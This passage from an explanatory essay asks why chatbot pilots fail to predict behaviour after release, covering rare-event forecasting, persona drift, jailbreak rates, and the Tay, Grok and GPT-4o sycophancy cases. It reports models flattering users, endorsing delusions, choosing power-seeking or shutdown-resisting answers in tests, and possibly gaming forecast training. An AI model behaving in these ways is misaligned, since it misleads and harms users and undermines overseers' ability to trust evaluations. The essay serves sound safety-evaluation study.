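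They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. With 1,000 queries, they treat the top score as one that about 1 query in 1,000 reaches, the next as one that 2 in 1,000 reach, and so on up to 10 in 1,000. They then find a and b using ordinary least squares, the standard way of drawing a line through scattered points.

The last step extends the line. By definition, one query in n scores above the level Q_ψ(n), so the logarithm of the share above it is log(1/n), or −log n. Substituting that into the line gives

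−log n = a × Q_ψ(n) + b

and therefore

Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The paper has log n − b in this formula, which doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses a plus sign instead. The developer converts the forecast score back into a probability by calculating exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n))).

Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the fitted line puts Q(100) at one in 100 million and Q(1,000) at one in 10,000. Then a is about −3.32 and b is about −14.28. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so the forecast score is −0.83 and the forecast probability is one in ten. Each tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent, from 10^−8 to 10^−4, then 10^−2, then 10^−1. The evaluation might well have shown no misbehaviour, since even its worst query misbehaved only once in 10,000 tries, yet the forecast is that a release 100 times larger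 will contain a query that misbehaves one time in ten.

With the minus sign, the answer would have been 99.96 per cent. Forecasts that inaccurate would not have matched the team's measurements, so the mistake is presumably in the write-up, not the experiments.

The method can also forecast the chance of at least one bad reply across a whole release. If every query gets one reply, that chance is 1 minus the product of (1 − q) over all queries, which becomes the simple detection formula when q is the same for every query. Jones and colleagues found that this chance could be high even when no single query was very risky.

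### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude trained to be helpful without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract the answer. The team divided these into small evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and larger deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They used each small set to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the large one, then checked the forecast. They tested two Claude models and the corresponding base models, which had not gone through post-training.

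On average, the forecast missed by a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which assumed that the scores followed a bell curve, missed by a factor of about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude). The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a higher figure of 86 per cent, which applies when 900 queries are used to predict the outcome of 90,000.

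If the average error and the 72 per cent figure cover the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so the absolute errors were small, but a developer deciding whether a fault will occur once a year or several times a day needs to know the order of magnitude.

Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it makes a model look safer than it is. The new method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell-curve method.

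Another experiment, by Jones and colleagues, was more relevant to personas. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different tones, in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave the model multiple-choice questions to test whether it would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. In one question, the model chose between helping a government agency analyse its existing policies and helping it create new ones. They wanted to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer that any system prompt would produce.

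The new method's average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. On questions where no system prompt in the small set had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. These questions resemble a pilot that finds no problems, and the new method's proportional advantage was smaller on them. The team acknowledged that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open conversation.

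In all these tests, Jones and colleagues assumed that evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution. They suggest using past queries or a small beta test to get a suitable sample, but they did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or a product reaches different people, as usually happens between a pilot and a wide release. They also never forecast the worst query more than three orders of magnitude beyond their evaluation data. They think the line could extend to billions of queries, which is possible but untested.

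### When the rare kind of conversation is missing

Anthropic's summary compares the method to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from measurements near the surface. The method can fail in the same way as that prediction. If a cold spring enters the lake near the bottom, even perfect measurements of the top few metres won't reveal it.

Schwarzer and Niekum identify three sources of error in the forecast. The first is random variation in the top scores, which tends to push the forecast too high with the usual settings. The second is that the tail of the scores may curve away from the fitted line, which can push the forecast either way. The third is a kind of query that is common enough to appear after release but too rare to appear in the evaluation. The fitted line then leaves out the queries that matter most, so the forecast is too low. For example, if a prompt occurs once in 100 million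 queries, an evaluation of a million queries would probably miss it, but a deployment of ten billion would include it about 100 times.

Jones and colleagues also tried the method on real ChatGPT prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The behaviour they looked for was a reply beginning with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, whereas only about a third of the earlier forecasts were underestimates. A likely reason is that, in the earlier tests, one model wrote all the queries for each question from the same instructions, while real users are more varied. The WildChat test was narrow, but it is probably a better guide to a pilot with real users than the earlier tests.

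Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned models to make their worst failures easier to predict, training them directly to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The training needs examples of the rare queries, so it can't help much with a kind of conversation that nobody has collected. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to score well without becoming safer.

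### The cost of measuring rare replies

Applying these methods to a pilot would require measuring elicitation probabilities for real users' messages, which can take a very large number of replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models and showed why one reply per request isn't enough. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. When 10,000 replies to each request were sampled at random, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of the requests.

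To avoid generating so many replies, the researchers altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that produces harmful replies far more often. They then gave each harmful reply a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to produce a certain insult, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. The average of these weights over all the replies estimates how often the original model would misbehave. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. It also worked for sycophancy, though only on 20 leading questions that the researchers had chosen because they might provoke it.

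Angell and colleagues also had another model reword the harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. This often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19 per cent. So a safe answer to one pilot user gives little assurance that the model will answer safely when someone else words the request differently.

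Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied even rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. At that rarity, ordinary sampling is impractical and some more sophisticated methods return an estimate of zero, which, like a pilot that finds no problems, is easily misread as proof that the behaviour never occurs. They argue that the choice of method should depend on whether an overestimate or an underestimate is worse. In their experiments on very small models, a method that tended to overestimate did best when they penalised underestimates heavily, while their own, less biased method often did best when they penalised both mistakes equally. A developer worried about a persona that might encourage self-harm would presumably accept some false alarms.

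Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and replies, not the long conversations where personas like Sydney tend to emerge. They suggest extending the method with a simulated user who responds to each of the model's messages. The result would then depend on how well the simulation imitates people who argue, confide or refuse to drop a subject.

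## How does wide release differ from the pilot?

A developer can extrapolate from a pilot only if the pilot is a fair sample of later use. If the conversations, the people and the system all stay the same, wide release only gives a rare fault more chances to appear. Usually all three change. After release, some people talk to the chatbot for weeks, others try to make it misbehave, and the company keeps changing the product. Any of these differences can cause a persona that could not have appeared in the pilot to appear every day.

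### Why long conversations go differently

At each turn, a model's input includes its own earlier replies. These are evidence of what sort of character is speaking, and the model tends to continue as that character. Suppose a lonely user writes something affectionate and the model answers a little more warmly than usual. The next input includes that answer and the user's delighted response, which make an even warmer reply more likely. Forty turns later the model may declare its love, which it probably would not have done if the user had asked for that at the start.

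The cleanest evidence for this kind of feedback comes from a task unrelated to character. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached. At every turn, the model had to look up the numbers for the words it received and add them to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. Even with an error-free history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes in the history rose. Larger models were no more resistant to earlier mistakes, but models that write out their reasoning before answering were unaffected by them.

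*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in real chats, called context pollution, in which errors, invented facts and habits of style in one reply carry over into later ones. In one conversation, the user asked for code that used one method of analysis and later asked for a different method, and the model kept a setting from the first that caused a bug in the second. When the researchers replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, GPT-5, acting as judge, often preferred the resulting answers to those given with the full history. The conversations were mostly practical, about things like coding and business, and nobody measured persona, but a habit of style that spreads from reply to reply is already close to a persona.

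Another explanation is that the system prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows, so the developer's instructions may have less and less influence on what the model writes next. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) calls this attention decay and cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the model in that study was Llama 2 70B talking to itself. That model is several generations old, and few customers use a chatbot that way, so the eight-round figure is a poor guide to current products.

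If the system prompt's influence fades, a chatbot that gets its character from that prompt should drift back to the model's ordinary manner, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* mentions work in which models did this. If the model's replies reinforce one another, it could end up with almost any persona, depending on how the conversation began. A pilot made up of two-turn conversations is too short for either process to develop.

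### How far models drift, and with whom

Lu and colleagues measured how Assistant-like a model's activations were throughout entire conversations. The conversations covered four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each subject, the team invented five users with 20 topics apiece, giving 100 conversations, and had another model play the user for up to 15 turns. They tested three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and used three others to play the user.

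The models moved slightly in the coding and writing conversations but stayed within the Assistant's range. They ended up much further from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, regardless of which model answered and which played the user. The simulated users were not trying to break the models. Painful disclosures, questions about the model's own nature, and requests to write in a particular voice all made the models drift.

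The model's position depended mainly on what the user had just written, which complicates the idea of gradual drift. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen took on the role of a broker of insider information and gave unethical advice. After a run of practical questions, it had returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused half the time when the user asked about obtaining a fake passport.

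If that is generally true, length matters mostly because of what people write late in a conversation. Few users begin by telling a chatbot that they will never speak to another human being, and those who do write this usually do so only after a long exchange. A pilot might therefore reveal the persona in short conversations if users sent such a message early, and might miss it in long ones if they kept switching to routine tasks such as editing a spreadsheet.

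Lu and colleagues also sent harmful requests to models that they had first told to play a role. Models complied more often when the role had taken them further from the Assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But movement away from the Assistant isn't harmful in itself, since an angel and a demon were about equally far away and the demon complied more.

The team also tested whether the drift was causing the harm. In one conversation, a user became convinced that they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the user's messages while keeping the model's activations within their normal range, Qwen gave measured answers instead. This is good evidence that the drift contributed, but it comes from a handful of conversations. The experiments also used simulated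 users and didn't include frontier models, and none of the models reasoned before answering.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts, each up to about 20 messages long, from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and other psychological harm while using chatbots. For each user message, the model saw the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. Another model checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic feelings.

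The researchers then gave the models more of the earlier conversation. With 350 additional messages, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. In a separate analysis, every extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and of romantic or similar behaviour by about 6, but had no clear effect on sycophancy. These increases remained after the researchers controlled for how often the earlier replies had already shown the same behaviour, so the models were not only copying their earlier replies.

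The figures describe what happens once a conversation has gone badly wrong. They don't measure how often that occurs, because Moore and colleagues chose stretches of conversation that contained the behaviour. GPT-4o had written most of the earlier replies, so a newer model was continuing a conversation that might never have reached that point if the newer model had written all the replies itself. Even so, a pilot would need some users with several hundred messages in one conversation before it could show the difference.

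Reasoning protected models from their own mistakes in arithmetic, but it doesn't seem to help much here. More reasoning made no statistically clear difference to GPT-5.4's delusional or romantic replies. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a test of social behaviour. The test's rules forbid, among other things, flattery, claims to have feelings, and failing to disclose being an AI when a user treats the chatbot as a person. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules in 30.8 per cent of checks without reasoning and in 30.9 to 31.6 per cent with it.

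The same team searched the WildChat collection for short conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no rules but a later one did. They found 229, none longer than five turns, and had 16 newer models answer at every turn. Grok 4.7, the best of them, broke at least one rule in 39 per cent of these conversations, compared with 32 per cent of a separate set of opening messages. All 15 models tested on both sets did worse on the conversations.

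Part of that increase occurs because several replies give a model several chances to break a rule. This explains the changes in rank less easily. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on the opening messages but 11th and 14th in the longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech much more often there. Someone who had judged them by their first replies would have overrated them, and a popular chatbot has many conversations every day that are longer than the ones tested.

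### Who is missing from the trial

Pilot users are rarely a random sample of the public. They may all speak the same language, work in the same industry, or have volunteered because they like new software.

What people use a model for can noticeably change how often it breaks the rules. Huang, Zhu and colleagues used two sets of opening messages. The first set came directly from real users, and 47.8 per cent of it was small talk. Models had rewritten the second set from other real messages, and 45.7 per cent of it was about personal development. GPT-4o broke the rules in 34.8 per cent of checks on the first set and 42.2 per cent on the second, while Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 36.8 to 28.1 per cent. The rewriting was also meant to make violations more likely, so the subject may not account for the whole difference. Still, a developer whose pilot attracted chatty users could get a rate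 several percentage points too high or too low, and would not know in advance which.

Language and culture may matter more, but there is less evidence about them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues tested only English conversations and warn that their results may not transfer to other languages, cultures or groups of users. A company that runs a regional trial and then launches worldwide assumes that its results will transfer across these differences.

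A pilot can easily miss persistent users because there are so few of them. *DelusionEval* drew its chat logs from a collection of 391,562 messages. The 18 people whose conversations it used supplied between 3 and 99 stretches of conversation each, so some account for far more of the recorded problems than others. One persistent user in a pilot could reveal more about late-night, obsessive conversations than hundreds of people who ask for recipes. A small trial may well include nobody like that, especially if the company has, for good reasons, asked vulnerable people not to take part.

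A wide release also reaches more people who want the chatbot to misbehave. Lu and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, that gave the model a character likely to go along with harmful requests. Their models gave harmful answers to between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of the questions without the jailbreak, and to between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent with it. Such prompts are hard to invent. Suppose only one person in 100,000 would think of a particular one. A pilot with 1,000 users has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person. A release to 10 million people includes about 100 of them, and once one posts the prompt online, anyone can copy it.

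After release, a successful provocation makes the next one more likely. Journalists and people on social media also spread the worst results, which attracts more users who try to reproduce them. The statistics of rare events leave out these effects because they treat each conversation as independent.

### XiaoIce and Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft learned how much a chatbot's users matter. It already had a popular chatbot in China called XiaoIce, which talked to people on the social network Weibo. Santa Clara University quotes an account of people turning to it after heartbreak or a lost job, and often telling it they loved it. According to Fortune (2016), Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, said XiaoIce's success had made the company curious how such a chatbot would do in "a radically different cultural environment".

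Tay was a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter for Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft said Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would also record conversations so it could adapt how it spoke to particular users.

XiaoIce's record looked reassuring. Microsoft said that 40 million people used it, while the technology site Ars Technica, cited in Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, counted more than 40 million conversations since late 2014, "apparently without major incident". If Ars Technica's count is right and none of those conversations went seriously wrong, the rule of three puts the rate of serious incidents below about one in 13 million, and hardly any chatbot pilot could produce a better figure.

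Microsoft had stress-tested its chatbot Tay and fitted it with filters. But within hours of its launch, Tay was repeating users' racist and political remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Microsoft's Peter Lee apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" and said they did not represent how the company had designed Tay. Microsoft blamed trolls for exploiting the fact that Tay based its replies on what people wrote to it.

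That explanation is plausible, since a chatbot that learns from its users will learn from the ones who try hardest to teach it something. Microsoft should have been able to foresee this before the launch. Lee's description of the two countries as radically different suggests that the company had thought about the change of audience, but mostly about whether Americans would enjoy the product.

The comparison with XiaoIce is imperfect, though. Fortune pointed out that XiaoIce had learned its language from a heavily censored web, where the authorities would probably have shut down anyone who trolled it. People in China may have been just as willing to corrupt a chatbot but had fewer opportunities. The software differed too. Tay was apparently similar to XiaoIce or based on it, but it worked in another language and learned from other data, and nobody outside Microsoft can say how much of the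 outcome was due to the users and how much to the program. Microsoft had also launched XiaoIce as a product in its own right, not as a trial of Tay. The episode is still a warning about regional trials, because even a large number of conversations in China did not show what would happen when the users and the rules around them changed.

Tay's exact weakness is less common now. The model behind a modern chatbot usually stays fixed until the developer retrains it, so one user's abuse doesn't alter what the next user gets. But a chatbot that reads other people's posts before it replies can still pick up their tone.

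### When the product changes

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, where users can summon it into public discussions. In early July 2025, Musk announced that an update had significantly improved it. A few days later, on 8 July, it began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

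xAI's explanation was that an update on 7 July had mistakenly added an old set of instructions to Grok's system prompt, ITC.ua (2025) reported. The company looked for the responsible lines by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Willison (2025) reproduced the lines it found. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and language of the post it was answering and reflect them in its reply. A third asked it to reply like a human and be engaging.

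None of these lines mentions Hitler, and a company that wanted a lively chatbot might use any of them. The line about tone is probably the most important. If someone summons Grok into a discussion full of extremist posts and its instructions are to match them, an extremist reply is the obvious way to comply. xAI said that the old code had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including those with extremist views. The update was active for 16 hours.

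xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as Wccftech quoted. This is true in the sense that the company had not retrained the model, which makes the case so relevant to pilots. A long and faultless trial of the same model with the previous system prompt would not have revealed this persona, because the persona came with the new instructions. But the model still had to be capable of playing the part. Another model with the same three lines might have been merely sarcastic.

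All of this relies on xAI's account of its own mistake, and an accident with old code is less embarrassing than a deliberate change that went wrong. Musk's announcement a few days earlier makes it reasonable to wonder how separate the two updates were. The answer hardly affects what a pilot can reveal, since Grok's character changed overnight in either case. A similar change had happened that May, when Grok started making false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that an employee had bypassed its code review to alter the chatbot.

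Other companies have changed more than the instructions. Microsoft moved Sydney to a different model between the trial in India and the launch, and the flattering GPT-4o came from several changes that OpenAI had combined in one update. Even when a company finds a fault in its pilot and corrects it with new instructions or more training, it releases a system that no pilot user has tried.

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little more on a small set of examples, perhaps to teach it one kind of task. In some cases, a model fine-tuned on something narrow begins to misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, because the model does badly on some unrelated questions and behaves well on others. A developer that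 fine-tunes its model after the pilot and then checks a few sample questions could easily miss the ones on which it misbehaves.

Zhang and colleagues varied the training schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task to see whether a model could learn it without behaving worse elsewhere. They found no convincing case in which the model learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They also compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The changes on the training examples overlapped moderately or highly with the changes on unrelated questions, which suggests that the training altered something general about the model as well as teaching it the task. This would fit the view that a model can take on a range of characters, and that examples of bad behaviour in one area make a bad character more likely everywhere, though the overlap doesn't prove it.

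Their most useful finding for a developer is that the misbehaviour was partly predictable. The original model's activations on the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. So the model in a pilot may already contain signs of how later training will change it. However, those signs are in its activations, and users see only its replies. Pilot conversations could be entirely normal even if one more round of training would make the model misaligned.

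Ordinary new versions raise a milder form of the same problem. Huang, Zhu and colleagues compared models released in September 2026 with their predecessors. Claude Opus 5.5 broke slightly fewer of their rules overall than earlier Opus models did, but it failed to tell users that it was an AI 16.3 percentage points more often than Claude Opus 4.7 did. A developer would have missed this increase if it had looked only at the overall score or relied on a pilot of the previous version.

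The product around a model can also change its behaviour. When Moore and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the harmed users' messages again, 50.3 per cent of the relevant replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 86.2 per cent in the original conversations, most of which had also been with GPT-4o. Much of this gap must come from selection, because conversations chosen for going badly will nearly always look better on a second attempt. But the original chats may also have had a system prompt, or a memory of what the user had written on other days, that the rerun lacked. Nobody can separate these causes using the published numbers. A company that pilots a model without its memory feature and then turns the feature on should not assume that the two versions will behave the same way.

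### What does carry over

A persona that is common in ordinary short use should appear in almost any pilot. If it appears in one in 20 first replies, whatever the user asks, 100 one-turn conversations have a 99 per cent chance of including it. Users don't have to be patient or malicious to see it, so it matters little that the pilot lacked the most persistent and the most malicious users.

The evidence from *EUDAIMONIA* supports this, at least for comparisons between models. The models ranked in largely the same order on opening messages and in longer conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra were the best two in both. Changing the subject from small talk to personal development affected the comparison even less, with a correlation of 0.92 between the models' rates on the two sets. A model that constantly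 flatters people in a small trial will very probably flatter them after release, but the people running the trial may not regard the flattery as a fault.

A bad pilot result is also informative in many cases where a clean one isn't. The public normally includes people like those in the pilot, who will keep having the same kinds of conversation. If the model was hostile to a few of them, it will be hostile to others like them unless the company changes something. A clean result is weaker evidence because wide release also brings people and conversations that the pilot didn't include. If XiaoIce had abused its users despite the censors, Microsoft would have had a strong reason to expect the same from Tay. XiaoIce's good behaviour was a much weaker reason to expect Tay to behave well.

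There are exceptions. A user may have edited the transcript. Or the pilot may have recruited experts who tried attacks that the public would take months to discover, so that a real fault appeared far more often in the pilot than it would in public use. An old complaint may also no longer apply if the company has since replaced the model, but the developer can easily check by repeating what the user did. For example, a user in India compared Sydney to another robot, and an engineer could have tried the same comparison on the new model in a few minutes.

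## Why did GPT-4o's user trial favour a sycophantic model?

Microsoft's product team apparently never read the complaints about Sydney. OpenAI did check what users thought of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users liked it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with people and flattered them at the expense of the truth or their own interests. OpenAI released it to all users and began withdrawing it four days later. The company later wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

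### What the review measured

At the time, OpenAI ran four kinds of check on each update. One was a set of offline evaluations covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The company treated the scores as a rough guide to how useful people would find the model, and this update's scores generally looked good.

In the spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to the model. They judged whether it seemed helpful and respectful, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The checks were meant to catch problems that the automated tests and user trials might miss.

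The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. They also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A sycophantic model harms users who have no malicious intent, so it could pass most of these tests. The last stage was a small A/B test, which measured users' approval of the model and how much they used it.

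None of the four tracked sycophancy. The Model Spec told models not to flatter users, and staff had discussed the risk, but OpenAI had not yet brought its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, into its release process. A test for sycophancy was feasible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that Anthropic had built one in 2022.

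### How training produced the flattery

The April update trained the model with an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

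Suppose the primary signal scores an honest but unwelcome reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users rate the honest reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, training favours the honest reply. Once users' ratings have more than about 29 per cent of the weight in the combined score, the flattering reply scores higher, and training makes replies like it more likely.

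The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. OpenAI tested such changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. That doesn't explain why OpenAI released the update, because the company also evaluated the combined model.

The exact cause is less certain than is usually claimed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff traced the problem to the weight given to exchanges that users liked, but OpenAI called its view an early assessment and attributed the problem to several changes. Willison was surprised that the company had apparently not trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before. It may have done so in some form, since its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described teaching models with such ratings as normal practice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that, in general,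 researchers often can't tell whether the reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

### Why the A/B test could not catch it

An A/B test shows which version gets more approval, but not why. Suppose 80 per cent of the ratings for the old version are positive. The new version gives slightly worse answers, which lowers that share by 1 percentage point, but it also flatters people, which raises it by 4. The test shows an improvement of 3 points, just as it would if the answers had become better. A larger trial would measure those 3 points more precisely, and so make the developer more confident in the wrong decision.

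OpenAI had also trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then checked it with the same kind of rating. Good ratings showed that the training had worked, but they were poor evidence that the model had become more helpful.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how far users' approval of a chatbot can differ from its benefit to them. In the study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some used a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the rest used a non-sycophantic version. Those who used the sycophantic version rated its replies 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing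 to repair the relationship.

An A/B test like OpenAI's would have recorded the higher ratings but not the effect on the quarrel. Nobody can say who was at fault in these 800 conflicts, so some people may have been right to feel vindicated. But a separate experiment found larger effects in the same direction, using written scenarios in which users of a large online forum had judged the narrator to be in the wrong.

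People may prefer a sycophantic chatbot even after trying alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A trial based on users' preferences may therefore measure how well a model makes them feel understood.

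Usage figures can mislead in a similar way. In autumn 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful, but it means OpenAI could not assume that a rise in daily use was good for its users.

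### HH and the decision to launch

For the April update, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and tried those on users. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Choosing the best-liked of several versions makes the problem worse, because if they are equally capable but some flatter more than others, the winner will probably be one of the more flattering ones.

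A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team thought HH felt off. The article describes the model as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. The team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, according to three employees, but the company based its decision on the metrics.

OpenAI agrees that some testers had doubts and that users' approval outweighed them. But it says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If the Slack channel existed before the launch, as the order of events in the Times article implies, the team had already identified sycophancy by name. Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests, or if testers described the flattery as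 a matter of tone.

OpenAI's account also leaves out return visits. Its A/B tests track usage, but it explains this launch only by saying that users liked the model. This matters because daily use had become an important measure of success inside the company, and it is a commercial goal as well as a sign of usefulness. Still, the Times does not show that anyone thought HH was harmful and released it anyway to increase use.

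Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* criticised OpenAI for going ahead despite recognised problems, even though sycophancy went against its own Model Spec and it had publicly committed to rigorous measurement.

Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, is more sympathetic. It points out that strange models are common during development, that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one, and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. OpenAI also had roughly a hundred or more other signals to consider. The testers may seem more reliable in hindsight than they did at the time. If they thought half of all updates felt slightly off, managers could learn very little from their unease about this one. OpenAI has not said how often testers raised such concerns.

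Expert testers could miss sycophancy too. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers behind the conflict experiments, told reporters that when the team made the chatbot's delivery more neutral but kept its content the same, "it made no difference" (WTOP News, *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users*, 2026). The effect depended on how the model judged the user's actions. Model Behavior noticed HH partly because its language was gushing. A version that endorsed every bad plan in a calm, professional tone might have satisfied both the users and the experts.

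### Four days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

The company watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Altman announced on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and that paying users should get it later that day.

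The public launch exposed the flattery because users could compare the replies they got. Someone whose business plan gets lavish praise may just think the plan is good, but the pattern is obvious when thousands of people post the same praise for very different plans. Users can also test for flattery by submitting a plainly bad idea. Praise that is pleasant at first may also become tiresome with repetition. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

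It isn't clear that the average user ever turned against HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the backlash to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and OpenAI's account gives no approval ratings for those two days. The ratings may well have stayed high while the complaints spread.

After the backlash, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that had a milder form of the same problem. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. In March, he and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. If each update is only a little more flattering than the one it replaces, every A/B test may look harmless while the model becomes much more flattering over time.

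The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The article does not tie each case to a particular version, but it reports that the problem lasted through the spring and summer, long after HH had gone. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Users exposed the praise for a cereal café within a weekend by mocking it publicly, but people in crisis were much less likely to post their conversations as a joke.

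### Which reforms did OpenAI carry out?

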